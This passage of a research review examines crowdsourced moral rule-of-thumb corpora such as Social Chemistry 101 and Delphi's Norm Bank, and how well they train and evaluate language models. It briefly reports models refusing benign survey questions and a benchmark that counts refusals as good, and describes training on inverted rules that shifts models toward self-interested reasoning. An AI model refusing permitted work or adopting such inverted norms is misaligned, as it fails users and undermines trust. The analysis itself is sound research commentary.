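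Scores near a weak baseline are still useful to someone who would otherwise hire the same crowdworkers. They mean that raters would find the model's individual rules about as acceptable as the ones those workers would write. This fits Strimling and colleagues' finding that models predict average ratings of behaviour better than individual people do. But thousands of rules from one model might not contain as much as thousands from a crowd.

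### How alike models' answers are

Nobody seems to have directly compared the variety of model-written and human-written rules of thumb, but recent studies have measured how similar answers are in other kinds of writing. They turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

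In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times per model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

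*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison exaggerates the effect, because two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary no matter who writes them. The paper therefore examines pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after accounting for this baseline.

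Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what time was compared to in each of 750 metaphors from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and without human answers to the same request, there is no way to tell whether the models repeat themselves more than a crowd would.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared the similarity of models' answers with that of people's answers. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with written answers from about three volunteers, and collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. Asking different models therefore recovers about half of the variety lost when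 one model is asked repeatedly instead of different people.

The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which might have inflated the overlap. But when Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model and a group of people barely changed. Basque was the only one of the 13 languages in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. None of the models was a closed frontier system, and some were tiny, so the exact figures may not apply to current frontier systems.

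Applying the method to rules of thumb would take care. "It is rude to interrupt people" and "It is rude to litter" have nearly the same form, so their similarity score could be high even though the norms are different. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection would be even stronger here, and a researcher would do better to count distinct norms, as in the invented example.

Some of the sameness may come from the training that turns a model into an assistant. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models, which have had only pretraining, continue Reddit conversations in more varied ways than models with later instruction training. If assistant training does reduce variety, a model's pretraining text may contain more norms than its assistant version tends to offer. The paper also describes a combined system that keeps almost all of the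 base model's variety while an instruction-trained model selects from candidate replies.

Changing the prompt also helps, but perhaps less than it appears to. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers that their labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Someone who asks for "unusual" rules of thumb might get the usual ones less often without getting many new ones.

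Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three prompts, but dropped the answers because they suspected that models had written most of them. For rules of thumb, the Moral Integrity Corpus already provides a human comparison. It predates ChatGPT and contains three workers' rules about each chatbot answer. A researcher could ask a current model for rules about the same answers, then count how many of the workers' norms it missed and how many good norms it added that none of the three workers had written.

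## Whether training on the corpora still improves models

A model that can write good rules unaided might still judge situations better after training on rules written by people. The best-known evidence is Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter model that Jiang and colleagues trained on the 1.7 million judgments in the Commonsense Norm Bank. Most of those judgments come from Social Chemistry 101, so Delphi is close to a test of what a model can learn from that corpus.

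### What Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgments

Delphi reads a line of text and returns a label and a short phrase. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It also agrees or disagrees with statements. To get enough false statements for training, the researchers used a program to reverse rules of thumb, so that "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" also yielded "it is rude to protect the feelings of others".

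Jiang and colleagues taught with examples rather than a few general principles for two reasons. First, principles conflict. Lying to protect a loved one's feelings breaks the rule against lying, while telling the truth breaks the rule against hurting people you love, and neither rule determines which should take priority. Earlier AI researchers had tried to write intelligence down as formal rules, but their systems couldn't handle the variety of real life. Second, Jiang and colleagues wanted to limit the influence of their own values, since choosing the principles decides a great deal in advance. They concede that they still made some value-laden choices.

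Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 1,000 Norm Bank items it had not seen in training. Three crowdworkers judged each answer, and by majority vote 92.8% of Delphi's answers were plausible. GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5%. In the 2021 preprint, they took GPT-3's score as proof that models need "moral textbooks", and in 2025 they repeated the argument with GPT-4's score added.

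Delphi needed surprisingly little of its training data to reach most of its accuracy, though. With 0.1% of the examples, or no more than about 1,700 judgments, it reached 86.9%. Training on the full dataset, a thousand times as much data, raised accuracy to 93.2% and so roughly halved the error rate, from 13.1% to 6.8%.

Variety also mattered more than volume. Training on a mix of bare actions ("speaking") and actions in context ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7% accuracy, while training on a set seven times larger that contained only bare actions gave 87.1%.

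### A test from the same source as the training data

The test items came from the same datasets as the training items and had gone through the same templates. Many must also have come from the same people, because only 137 workers wrote the rules in Social Chemistry 101. Unlike GPT-3 and GPT-4, Delphi had been trained on this crowd's answers, so it could score well partly by learning how the crowd phrases them and where it draws the line between bad behaviour and personal choice.

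GPT-3's results suggest that this matters a lot. With up to 30 solved examples in the prompt, its score rose from 60.2% to 82.8%, which closed about 69% of the gap to Delphi without any training. Thirty examples can't convey much about everyday morality, so GPT-3 had presumably learned most of the norms already, and the examples mainly showed what sort of answer was expected. GPT-4's score of 79.5% fits this explanation, since it is lower than GPT-3's score with examples, and GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned less about everyday life.

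Some of Delphi's other tests are more independent. The researchers wrote 259 new situations by adding context to simple actions, and Delphi's accuracy on them was 16.1% higher than GPT-3's. Whenever the added context changed people's judgment, Delphi's output shifted in the same direction.

They also trained Delphi on 100 examples from each of two hate speech datasets, and it beat the best comparison model by 4.05% on one and 5.81% on the other. On ETHICS, a benchmark with separate tasks for moral frameworks such as utilitarianism and deontology, training on 100 examples per task gave relative improvements of 2.5% to 100.9%.

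Training on the Norm Bank taught Delphi something that carried over to other tasks. But the hate speech and ETHICS tests compared Delphi only with T5 and UNICORN, the two models it was built from, which are older and much weaker than GPT-4. The hate speech result may also have come more from the Norm Bank's social bias dataset than from its rules of thumb.

### Labels that models give themselves

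The GPT-4 figure is years out of date, and there are few results for newer models on the Norm Bank. The most useful come from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), which used four open models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B). The paper tested whether a model could correctly label 2,024 yes-or-no items from the Norm Bank, such as whether it is true that "it's polite to quit a job with no notice", without any human answers to learn from.

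Their method looks for the set of labels that hangs together best. It maximises Σ log *p*(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>, *L*<sub>−i</sub>), where *x*<sub>i</sub> is an item, *y*<sub>i</sub> is its proposed label, and *L*<sub>−i</sub> is all the other items with their proposed labels. Contradictory labels incur a penalty. The search runs as follows:

1. A few items get random labels.
2. The model proposes a label for another item, or a new label for an old one.
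3. The program repairs any contradictions.
4. It keeps the change if the total score goes up, and occasionally even if it doesn't, so that the search does not get stuck.

This procedure does not refer to morality, so it can find the moral labels only if the difference between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is already prominent in what the model learned from pretraining.

Each of the four models' own labels agreed with the human labels at least 81% of the time, which matched or beat the results of fine-tuning on the human labels. Alizadeh and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on its own labels, and three of the four did slightly better than with human labels. Adding many human-labelled examples to the prompts of the chat versions brought only marginal gains, whereas GPT-3 had gained 22.6 points from such examples. The newer chat models may have less to learn about the format.

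This is a serious problem for the moral textbook argument, but the comparison has weaknesses. The human-label condition used a sample of only 2,024 items, so it doesn't show what the full 1.7 million would add. It also started from the chat versions of the models, while the self-labelling started from the pretrained-only versions. And if the pretraining text included Social Chemistry 101, some of the "unsupervised" labels could be memorized human labels.

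On ETHICS, human labels did better. Models fine-tuned on them beat the self-generated labels, which drew level on most tasks only after further training.

A third test favours Delphi more strongly. Alizadeh and colleagues reused the 8,094 statements about human rights on which Delphi had failed in 1.3% of cases. The chat models failed in 9.85% on average, and the self-generated labels were wrong in 4.1%. Much of the difference may arise because the statements can mean either that people are entitled to a right or that they enjoy it in practice. But Delphi was tested on the same statements, and training on the Norm Bank seems to have taught it which meaning people intend.

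### An older result from NormBank

When Ziems and colleagues released NormBank in 2023, they tested whether training on it would help a model with other tasks. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to predict NormBank's labels, and then trained it on another task.

Training RoBERTa on norm data first raised its accuracy from 68.3% to 68.7% on real-life anecdotes that call for a moral verdict, and from 64.3% to 71.1% on the task of choosing the worse of two actions. Training it first on Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about people's motives and feelings, raised accuracy on the second task to 70.9%, so most of that gain evidently came from practice with social situations in general. RoBERTa had much more to learn about those than a current model does, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

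### Fine-tuning newer models on the corpora

*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 10,000 examples from Social Chemistry 101 and, separately, from the Moral Integrity Corpus. The two tasks were to write the rule of thumb for a situation and to give only the judgment, such as "you should".

Naming the relevant moral foundation first helped the model write the rule. Mistral's score for wording shared with the human rule rose from 0.21 to 0.40 on Social Chemistry 101, and from 0.17 to 0.38 on the Moral Integrity Corpus. Writing a rule of thumb before the judgment was less reliable. It doubled the judgment score on Social Chemistry 101 but slightly lowered it on the Moral Integrity Corpus.

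These figures compare one way of training with another. The main results don't include a model that was only given a good prompt, so they don't show that training on the corpora works better than prompting alone. The figures also measure how closely an output resembles the crowdworker's sentence, not how good the output is.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also trained BERT, a small model from 2018, to sort situations and rules by moral foundation. With rules, it learned the training examples almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. When they simplified the task to two categories and kept adding training examples, accuracy on new situations did not improve for Social Chemistry 101 and improved only slightly for the Moral Integrity Corpus. Accuracy kept rising on a comparison task, which was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

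### Why similar wording is a poor guide

Liu, Jiang and colleagues offer the explanation that moral judgment depends on what people infer from a situation, while language models learn the meaning of words from the words around them. Two of their examples from Social Chemistry 101 are "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed". Workers filed both under authority. The sentences share almost no vocabulary, so a reader has to think about parents, children and who may tell whom what to do to see the connection. In a film review, by contrast, words like "dull" and "moving" largely reveal whether the reviewer liked the film.

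Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic, meaning that it draws on context and what speakers leave unsaid. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example. A model may refuse a prompt about shooting immigrants but accept "let's donate a boat for them to go home", which expresses similar hostility without hostile words.

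To see whether fine-tuned models rely on resemblance, Liu, Jiang and colleagues compared each test situation with a sample of training situations. They scored each training example as

*S* = cos(*h*<sub>train</sub>, *h*<sub>test</sub>) × *p*(*y*<sub>train</sub> | *x*<sub>train</sub>).

The first factor is how similar the model's internal representations of the two situations are. The second is how well the model has learned to give the training example's answer, *y*<sub>train</sub>, in that example's situation, *x*<sub>train</sub>. They then checked whether the model was more likely to answer the test situation with the answers from high-scoring examples than with those from low-scoring ones. This was true in 91% to almost 100% of cases, compared with about half by chance.

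A model that works this way should do well on a new situation that resembles one it has seen, and badly on one that doesn't. Naming the moral foundation first made the models depend less on close matches, but in most cases the examples they relied on were no more likely to share the test situation's foundation.

The diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. Models trained on film reviews also relied on examples with the wrong label about half the time, yet those models generalise well, so this pattern can't by itself explain the failure. Noisy labels could explain some of it. Most rules in Social Chemistry 101 have labels from only one worker, and another worker might well have labelled the birthday party as care. Liu, Jiang and colleagues argue that the task can't be too hard because BERT fitted the training data, but a neural network can fit inconsistent labels by memorising them.

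Delphi is also evidence against the claim that models respond only to surface wording. It judges "killing a bear to save a child" and "killing a bear to please a child" differently, though the phrases differ by one word. Frontier models also handled the unusual pairings of behaviour and situation in the survey by Strimling and colleagues. The poor generalisation is therefore specific to small models fine-tuned on situations and labels. Larger models seem to get much of the missing context from pretraining.

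### Adding explanations to the labels

If labels leave out the inference, one remedy is to write it down. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for the Moral Integrity Corpus in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*. They kept the 26% of examples on which all annotators agreed and had a DeepSeek model explain each one in steps: what actions the chatbot's reply mentions, what would follow from them, which moral foundations they uphold or violate, and what attitude the reply expresses toward the consequences. DeepSeek also received the human judgment and explained it.

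Three small models were then trained to classify replies as acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The table shows their accuracy on examples outside the training set.

| Model | Labels only, 5,000 examples | Labels only, 23,500 examples | With explanations, 5,000 examples | With explanations, 23,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.1% | 17.9% | 70.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.0% | 24.9% | 75.0% | 76.6% |
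| Mistral 7B | 41.8% | 48.6% | 69.4% | 70.4% |

The explanations made a very large difference, but using nearly five times as many examples had almost no effect. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, also written by DeepSeek, the models scored between 63% and 67%.

However, the figures for labels only are suspiciously low. A model that always gave the most common of three answers would be right at least a third of the time, so an accuracy of 15% suggests that training went wrong or that the model often failed to give a usable answer. The explanations therefore probably help less than the table suggests.

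The human labels did contribute something. When Liu, Chen and colleagues asked DeepSeek for its own judgments, they matched the annotators' only 46.6% of the time, although the annotators all agreed on these examples. A small model that had copied DeepSeek's judgments would presumably have scored near that figure, not above 70%. As with GPT-3 and the Norm Bank, though, a few solved examples in DeepSeek's prompt might have closed much of the gap, because "neutral" can mean several things without examples of how the annotators used it.

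Chen and colleagues extended the method to correcting bad replies. They trained models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on the Moral Integrity Corpus, which is well suited to this because it includes revised versions of the chatbot answers. They then tested the models on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, where the task was to remove the harm from a reply.

| Model | Prompting only | Trained without explanations | Trained on the Moral Integrity Corpus with explanations |
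|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.4% | 60.5% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.5% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.2% | 88.9% | 91.2% |

This is better evidence of generalisation than a test on more of the same corpus, because the harmful replies come from a different source. The two larger models achieved most of their gain without explanations. An automated judge decided whether each revised reply was still harmful, so a bland or evasive answer might have passed.

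On a test of social bias, the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which training method did best. Whichever is right, Qwen3 4B, the newest of the three models, corrected 88% to 94% of biased answers with prompting alone, and fell below 80% after either ordinary step-by-step training or training without explanations. Fine-tuning can make a model worse at something it could already do. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also found that training Mistral on moral tasks hurt its ability to predict ordinary web text more than training it on film reviews did.

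A different training method can also produce large gains from a small amount of human data. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) started from 680 human-annotated dilemmas and used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of giving the model answers to copy. The model earned rewards for its decision and for reasoning in line with a given moral theory. It became much more consistent with utilitarian and deontological reasoning on dilemmas unlike those in training. The dilemmas aren't rules of thumb, and learning to apply a named theory is different from learning what people find rude, but the result counts against any general claim that moral training can't generalise.

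### Turning the rules upside down

Training on norms can also change the reasons a model gives for its actions. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) trained on 2,894 high-agreement rules about fairness and cheating from Social Chemistry 101. GPT-5 mini expanded each situation from an average of 11 words into a scenario of about 250, and wrote an inverted version of every rule for a second training set.

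The researchers trained three open models of 9 to 12 billion parameters on one set or the other, then gave them 100 dilemmas in which they had to choose an action and explain it. In some, a personal assistant discovers that its user is hiding an addiction or a debt from a partner. In others, a personnel system finds that favouritism kept a qualified candidate from getting a job.

Training on the inverted rules shifted all three models' explanations from mostly appealing to safety to appealing to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation or avoiding consequences. Fewer than 3,000 examples were enough, even with a method that trains only a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged.

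It is hard to credit the crowdworkers with this effect. GPT-5 mini wrote the inverted material, which was also 2.3 times as long as the ordinary material, so the models may have picked up its cynical style along with its norms. Nguyen and colleagues also suppressed or brought out the same behaviour with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A developer who wants a model to respect a norm can try a system prompt first, with little effort.

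### Small models and frontier models

The case for training is strongest for small models with a narrow job. Someone who wants to screen millions of messages can't always afford to run a frontier model on each one, and a small classifier is good enough if it has learned what people consider acceptable. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa and a similar small model identified moral foundations in text much better than large language models did. The large models tended to overlook moral content, and changing the prompt helped little and sometimes made the results worse. A specialized model can also be easier to update, like the separate rule-writing model that Kim and colleagues trained.

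Even these models rarely need a whole corpus. Delphi got most of its accuracy from about 1,700 judgments, and the models trained on the Moral Integrity Corpus did nearly as well with 5,000 examples as with 23,500. The small norm-writing model in *NORMCRAFT* started from only 610 older norms. A team starting today could probably collect a few thousand careful judgments for its own purpose instead of using a corpus of roughly 290,000 rules.

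The evidence about frontier models is indirect, because none of these studies fine-tuned one. The largest model Alizadeh and colleagues used has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024. But frontier models already predict the average rating of everyday behaviour better than almost any individual, so training them on judgments from 137 people would add little to what they know about norms in general. They could learn the habits of those 137 people, which would help them predict more of those people's answers but is otherwise of doubtful benefit.

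Training on these corpora might still help frontier models act on the norms they know. Delphi's judgments have already guided research systems this way, for example by steering agents in text-based games away from harmful actions. To find out whether a corpus would do the same for a frontier model, researchers would have to train one copy of the model on it, give another copy only a written instruction to follow the same norms, and compare how the two behave in situations neither has seen.

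It is unclear whether developers of frontier models train on these corpora. Nguyen and colleagues write that AI systems are "frequently trained" on datasets such as Social Chemistry 101, but they cite the datasets as support, not any commercial model. The access form for the Commonsense Norm Bank limits it to research, which should discourage commercial use of that version. But a developer could train on Social Chemistry 101 itself without announcing it, and a web crawler gathering pretraining data could pick it up without anyone choosing to include it.

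## Whether the corpora can serve as a reference for evaluation

A corpus that adds little as training data could still be useful for testing a model. But rules of thumb are statements, so evaluators first have to turn them into tasks that a model can get right or wrong.

### How a rule becomes a test item

*TRUSTGPT* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and seven other chatbots with material from Social Chemistry 101. Each rule in that corpus splits into an action and a judgment, so the researchers showed a model an action, such as "keeping things clean", and asked it to choose between "it's okay", "it's good" and "it's wrong". They treated the judgment in the rule as the correct answer.

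Workers had phrased their judgments in many ways, and TrustGPT reduces the most frequent phrases to three answers:

| Answer | Phrases that count as this answer |
|---|---|
| It's good | should, you should, expected, it's expected |
| It's wrong | you shouldn't, shouldn't, it's wrong, it's not okay, it's rude |
| It's okay | it's ok, it's normal, is understandable, it's reasonable |

TrustGPT puts "rude" and "wrong" in the same row, so bad manners count the same as theft. It also treats "understandable" as equivalent to "normal", although the word usually excuses an action without approving of it. Its treatment of "expected" is the oddest, because *Social Chemistry 101* puts that word with "OK" in the middle of a five-point scale, with wearing clothes and showing up to work on time as examples. On that scale, "good" starts with favours like driving a friend to the airport. A model that calls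 wearing clothes merely okay therefore agrees with the corpus's scale but would fail a TrustGPT item based on the rule that people are expected to wear clothes.

The benchmark also leaves out the situation in which an action takes place. For example, "hiding things from your loved ones" could mean hiding an affair or a birthday present.

Because reasonable people can disagree about such items, the benchmark has a lenient score as well as a strict one. According to the paper's text, the lenient score also accepts "it's okay" for any item labelled good or wrong. The test had 200 good items, 200 wrong ones and 100 okay ones, so a model that always answered "it's okay" would get 100%. The printed formula instead gives credit when the label is "okay" and the model answers otherwise, so that model would get 20%, and one that always answered "it's good" would get 60%. ChatGPT's lenient score was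 above 90%, but how to interpret it depends on which version of the score the researchers calculated. On the strict score, most models got more than 50%, compared with 40% for always answering "it's good".

Another part of the benchmark counts refusals as a sign of good values. That makes sense when the model is asked to say something toxic. But for actions condemned in the corpus, the model is asked to say something benign, and it still loses marks for complying.

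### The same models at 100% and at 30%

A more recent result looks like a serious failure of current models. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, ran a pilot with six OpenAI models on 100 items from each of three datasets:

| Model | Moral Stories | ETHICS | Social Chemistry 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 67% | 31% |
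| GPT-5 | 100% | 82% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 81% | 32% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 81% | 31% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 84% | 30.6% |

The models get perfect scores because each Moral Stories item includes the norm, so they only have to pick the action that follows it. For example, if the norm is that it's responsible to keep children safe, cameras in the yard are a better choice than an electric fence. The task requires reading comprehension but hardly any moral knowledge. The dataset may still be useful for small models, but a test on which GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 both get everything right can't measure progress between them.

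Huang, Kwak and An tested models on the Social Chemistry 101 label that rates a rule's action from very bad (−2) to very good (+2). Random guessing would get 20%. They conclude that models struggle to interpret nuanced social expectations.

That is hard to believe of models that predict average ratings of everyday behaviour better than most individuals do. The scores are also suspiciously close. The six models differ by up to 17 points on ETHICS, but here the strongest and weakest are within two points of each other, and GPT-5 comes last.

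The paper's main experiment gives another reason for doubt. It used 400 items from each dataset and a revised prompt, and GPT-5 scored 51.9% on Social Chemistry 101. The 22-point difference from the earlier result is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to the choice of items. The model hadn't changed, so something about the prompt or the scoring must have affected the result.

Noisy labels could explain part of the low scores, since most rules were each labelled by only one worker. But noise would have lowered the scores in both experiments, so it can't explain the gap between them.

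The most likely explanation is a mismatch between the question and the label. The models had to judge a situation and complete the sentence "The action is morally…" in their own words. But according to the appendix of *Social Chemistry 101*, workers labeled the action with the opinion expressed in the rule, not their own. They could register disagreement separately by estimating how many people would agree with that opinion. The appendix gives "Murdering people is great" as an example of a view that almost nobody holds. If a worker had written that as a rule, its label would be "very good", and a benchmark that ignored the agreement estimate would mark a model wrong for saying that murder is bad.

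The action a rule judges may also differ from the action in the situation. In one of the paper's sample items, someone refuses to be a bridesmaid at a friend's wedding. The rule is that people are expected to take part in the big events in their friends' lives, and its label is 0, for "expected/OK". That label applies to taking part, not to refusing. A model that rates the refusal by the rule should call it somewhat bad, which doesn't match the label, while a model that goes against the rule and calls the refusal perfectly fine is scored as correct.

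Most situations also have several rules, often about different people. For the friend who stole and got punched, the label might be about injury, theft, betrayal or the wish for revenge, depending on which rule the researcher happened to pick. A single verdict on the situation can't match all of those labels.

Finally, an open verdict can be hard to place on a five-point scale, since "morally wrong" could mean −1 or −2. Keyword matching could not score hedged verdicts such as "morally questionable" in the pilot's ETHICS items, and it would presumably have even more trouble with five categories.

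Some other findings make more sense if many of the labels are answers to the wrong question. In the main experiment, the open model Llama 3.3 70B beat GPT-5 on Social Chemistry 101 (56.8% against 51.9%), although GPT-5 was 24 points ahead on Moral Stories. In the pilot, GPT-4o mini scored the ethical soundness of each reasoning step, and every model averaged above 80% even though most verdicts didn't match the label. Huang, Kwak and An take this as evidence that a model can sound moral without judging correctly, but the results would look the same if the models reasoned well and the labels were wrong.

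To confirm the mismatch, someone would have to show people the models' "wrong" verdicts and ask whether they agree. The corpus already labels whether the character performs the rule's action, so a test could drop cases like the bridesmaid. It could also drop rules with low estimated agreement and ask about the rule's action directly.

### Fifty people per rule

Galarnyk and colleagues avoided the mismatch in their study of the 400 rules with 50 labels each by asking the models the same question the workers had answered.

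Their measure numbers the five options from 0 (under 1%) to 4 (over 90%) and averages the distance between the model's answers and the workers' over all the rules:

distance = (1/*n*) Σ |*h*<sub>i</sub> − *m*<sub>i</sub>|

Here *h*<sub>i</sub> is the workers' most common answer to rule *i*, and *m*<sub>i</sub> is the model's answer. Suppose 20 of the 50 workers choose "75% to 90%" (option 3) for one rule, more than choose any other option. A model that answers "50%" (option 2) is one step away. If options 1 and 2 tie on another rule, the measure uses 1.5, so a model that answers 1 is half a step away. A refusal counts as four steps. For four rules with distances of 1, 0.5, 0 and a refusal, the average is 5.5/4, or about 1.4, and most of that comes from the refusal.

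Refusals affected some results. With the simplest prompt, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer for 20 of the 400 rules, and these refusals contributed 0.20 of its average distance of 0.79. The largest Llama model declined to estimate how many people think it is normal for married couples to have sex.

Galarnyk and colleagues tried three prompts. One listed only the options, another added a short description of each, and the third put the descriptions in a table. Averaging their results over the four sources of rules gives these distances:

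| Model | Options only | With descriptions | Descriptions in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic | 0.85 | 1.43 | 0.51 |
| DBRX | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.78 | 1.12 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 2.46 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
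| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Most models were within about one step of the workers' most common answer, but the layout of the prompt often mattered more than the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from last place to fourth when the descriptions were in a table, which put it ahead of GPT-4o with any prompt. If most rules are widely accepted, a program that always answered "75% to 90%" might do quite well without reading them, so it would help to know its score.

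The finding that these models came closest to younger and, less clearly, better-off workers depends on small groups. Only 15 of the 100 workers were in the income group that most models matched best. Each rule went to half of the workers, so about seven or eight people in that group answered a typical rule. With five options to choose from, one person could often change the group's most common answer.

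The workers also disagreed among themselves. Galarnyk and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, defined as

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub>/*D*<sub>e</sub>

where *D*<sub>o</sub> is how much labels for the same rule differ, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is how much they would differ by chance, if someone shuffled all the labels across the rules. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that two labels for the same rule are no more alike than two labels for different rules. The workers' alpha was −0.032. For the models it was 0.109 to 0.155, depending on the prompt.

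Taken at face value, the workers' figure means that knowing which rule a worker read doesn't help you predict the answer. But alpha can also be low when workers mostly agree. Suppose two rules get ten labels each, and for each rule nine workers choose "75% to 90%" and one chooses "50%". Two labels for the same rule differ 20% of the time. Two labels drawn from all twenty differ about 18.9% of the time, because both rules got the same answers. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.200/0.189, or about −0.06. Alpha would be near zero for the same reason if workers thought most of the 400 rules were about equally popular.

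The exact figure is puzzling too, because with 50 labels for every rule, alpha can't fall below about −1/49, or −0.02. Perhaps some labels were missing, or the calculation treated groups of workers as single annotators. It is safest to read the result as agreement of about zero on this measure, without concluding that workers actively contradicted each other.

### Why one label is not enough

Suppose 60% of people would call an action okay and 40% would call it wrong, and a corpus contains one randomly chosen person's label. A model that knows the split and always gives the majority answer will match the label only 60% of the time. In general, the best possible accuracy is the share of people who hold the majority view, averaged across items. Without several labels per item, nobody can calculate that maximum or tell whether GPT-5's 51.9% is far below it.

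A set of answers from many people solves this problem and also makes it possible to test whether a model's probabilities match the split in people's answers. Suppose 30 of 50 workers call an action okay and 20 call it wrong. One model gives "okay" a probability of 95%, and another gives it 60%. Both get the majority answer right, so their accuracy is the same. But half the sum of the absolute differences between each model's probabilities and the workers' shares is 0.35 for the first model, which is overconfident, and 0 for the second. Only the full distribution of answers shows that the second model better reflects the workers' disagreement.

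Galarnyk and colleagues had the distributions but reduced each one to its most common answer, so a split of 26 to 24 counts the same as a unanimous vote. They list this among the study's limitations.

Even with fifty labels per item, the standard error for an evenly divided question is about 7 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish a consensus from a controversy, but too large to distinguish 55% from 45%. The 555-scenario survey has about as many ratings per item, from a more balanced sample.

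The labels for the 400 rules are workers' guesses about what others think, and people tend to overestimate how many others share their views. A poll could find the right answers by asking a representative sample whether they themselves agree with each rule. It would then be possible to tell whether the workers or the models guessed better, which the labels alone can't show.

### Whether models have already seen the answers

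Any old public dataset may be contaminated, meaning that its test items appear in a model's training data. Huang, Kwak and An acknowledge that their three datasets predate the models and may be in the pretraining text, which would inflate accuracy, but they did not test for memorisation.

The scores don't show whether there was contamination. A model could have memorised thousands of rules and still score low on Social Chemistry 101 by failing items whose labels record the answer to a different question. A model could also get a perfect score on Moral Stories without having seen the items, because they are so easy.

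Keeping the Social Chemistry 101 file out of the training data wouldn't be enough to prevent contamination, because more than half of its situations are titles of Reddit posts that were online before the corpus existed. Some come from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and other users vote on who was in the wrong, so a model may have read the whole story and the verdict without seeing the corpus.

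Researchers can check for memorisation by giving a model the start of a rule and seeing whether it completes the rest word for word. Most rules are too predictable for this, since anyone might finish "It is good to be" with "patient". Rules that contain mistakes are better tests. The corpus includes the rule "It is dramatic to run to the doctor everytime your child feels sick", and a model that supplied the second half with "everytime" as one word would very probably have been trained on it. If a model's developers publish its training text, researchers could search that text for the corpus.

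A model can also benefit from having seen an item even if it can't recite it. To detect this, researchers would need to collect new situations of the same kind, have people label them under the original instructions, and compare the model's accuracy on old and new items. Lower accuracy on the new items might still come from changes in norms or workers since 2020. Rewording old items takes less work, and Schröder and colleagues found that small changes to published moral scenarios made models agree less with people.

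### Tests that go beyond short rules

Several benchmarks from 2026 use more detailed material. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which three guests advise listeners. In one, a woman doesn't mind her boyfriend seeing his ex, but he mentions these meetings only when she asks. A rule that it's okay to stay friends with an ex would be true but wouldn't help her, because she is bothered by the secrecy.

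A model answers each dilemma in its own words. Other models then extract the options it recommends or advises against and match them with the panel's. The panel discussed about eight options per dilemma on average, which gives some idea of how much a single label leaves out. One score, stated agreement, is the number of matching recommendations divided by the total number from both sides. The other, explicit agreement, is the share of options mentioned by both sides on which they take the same view. If the panel and the model each discuss eight options, have three in common, and agree on two of those three, stated agreement is 2/16, or 0.125, and explicit agreement is 2/3.

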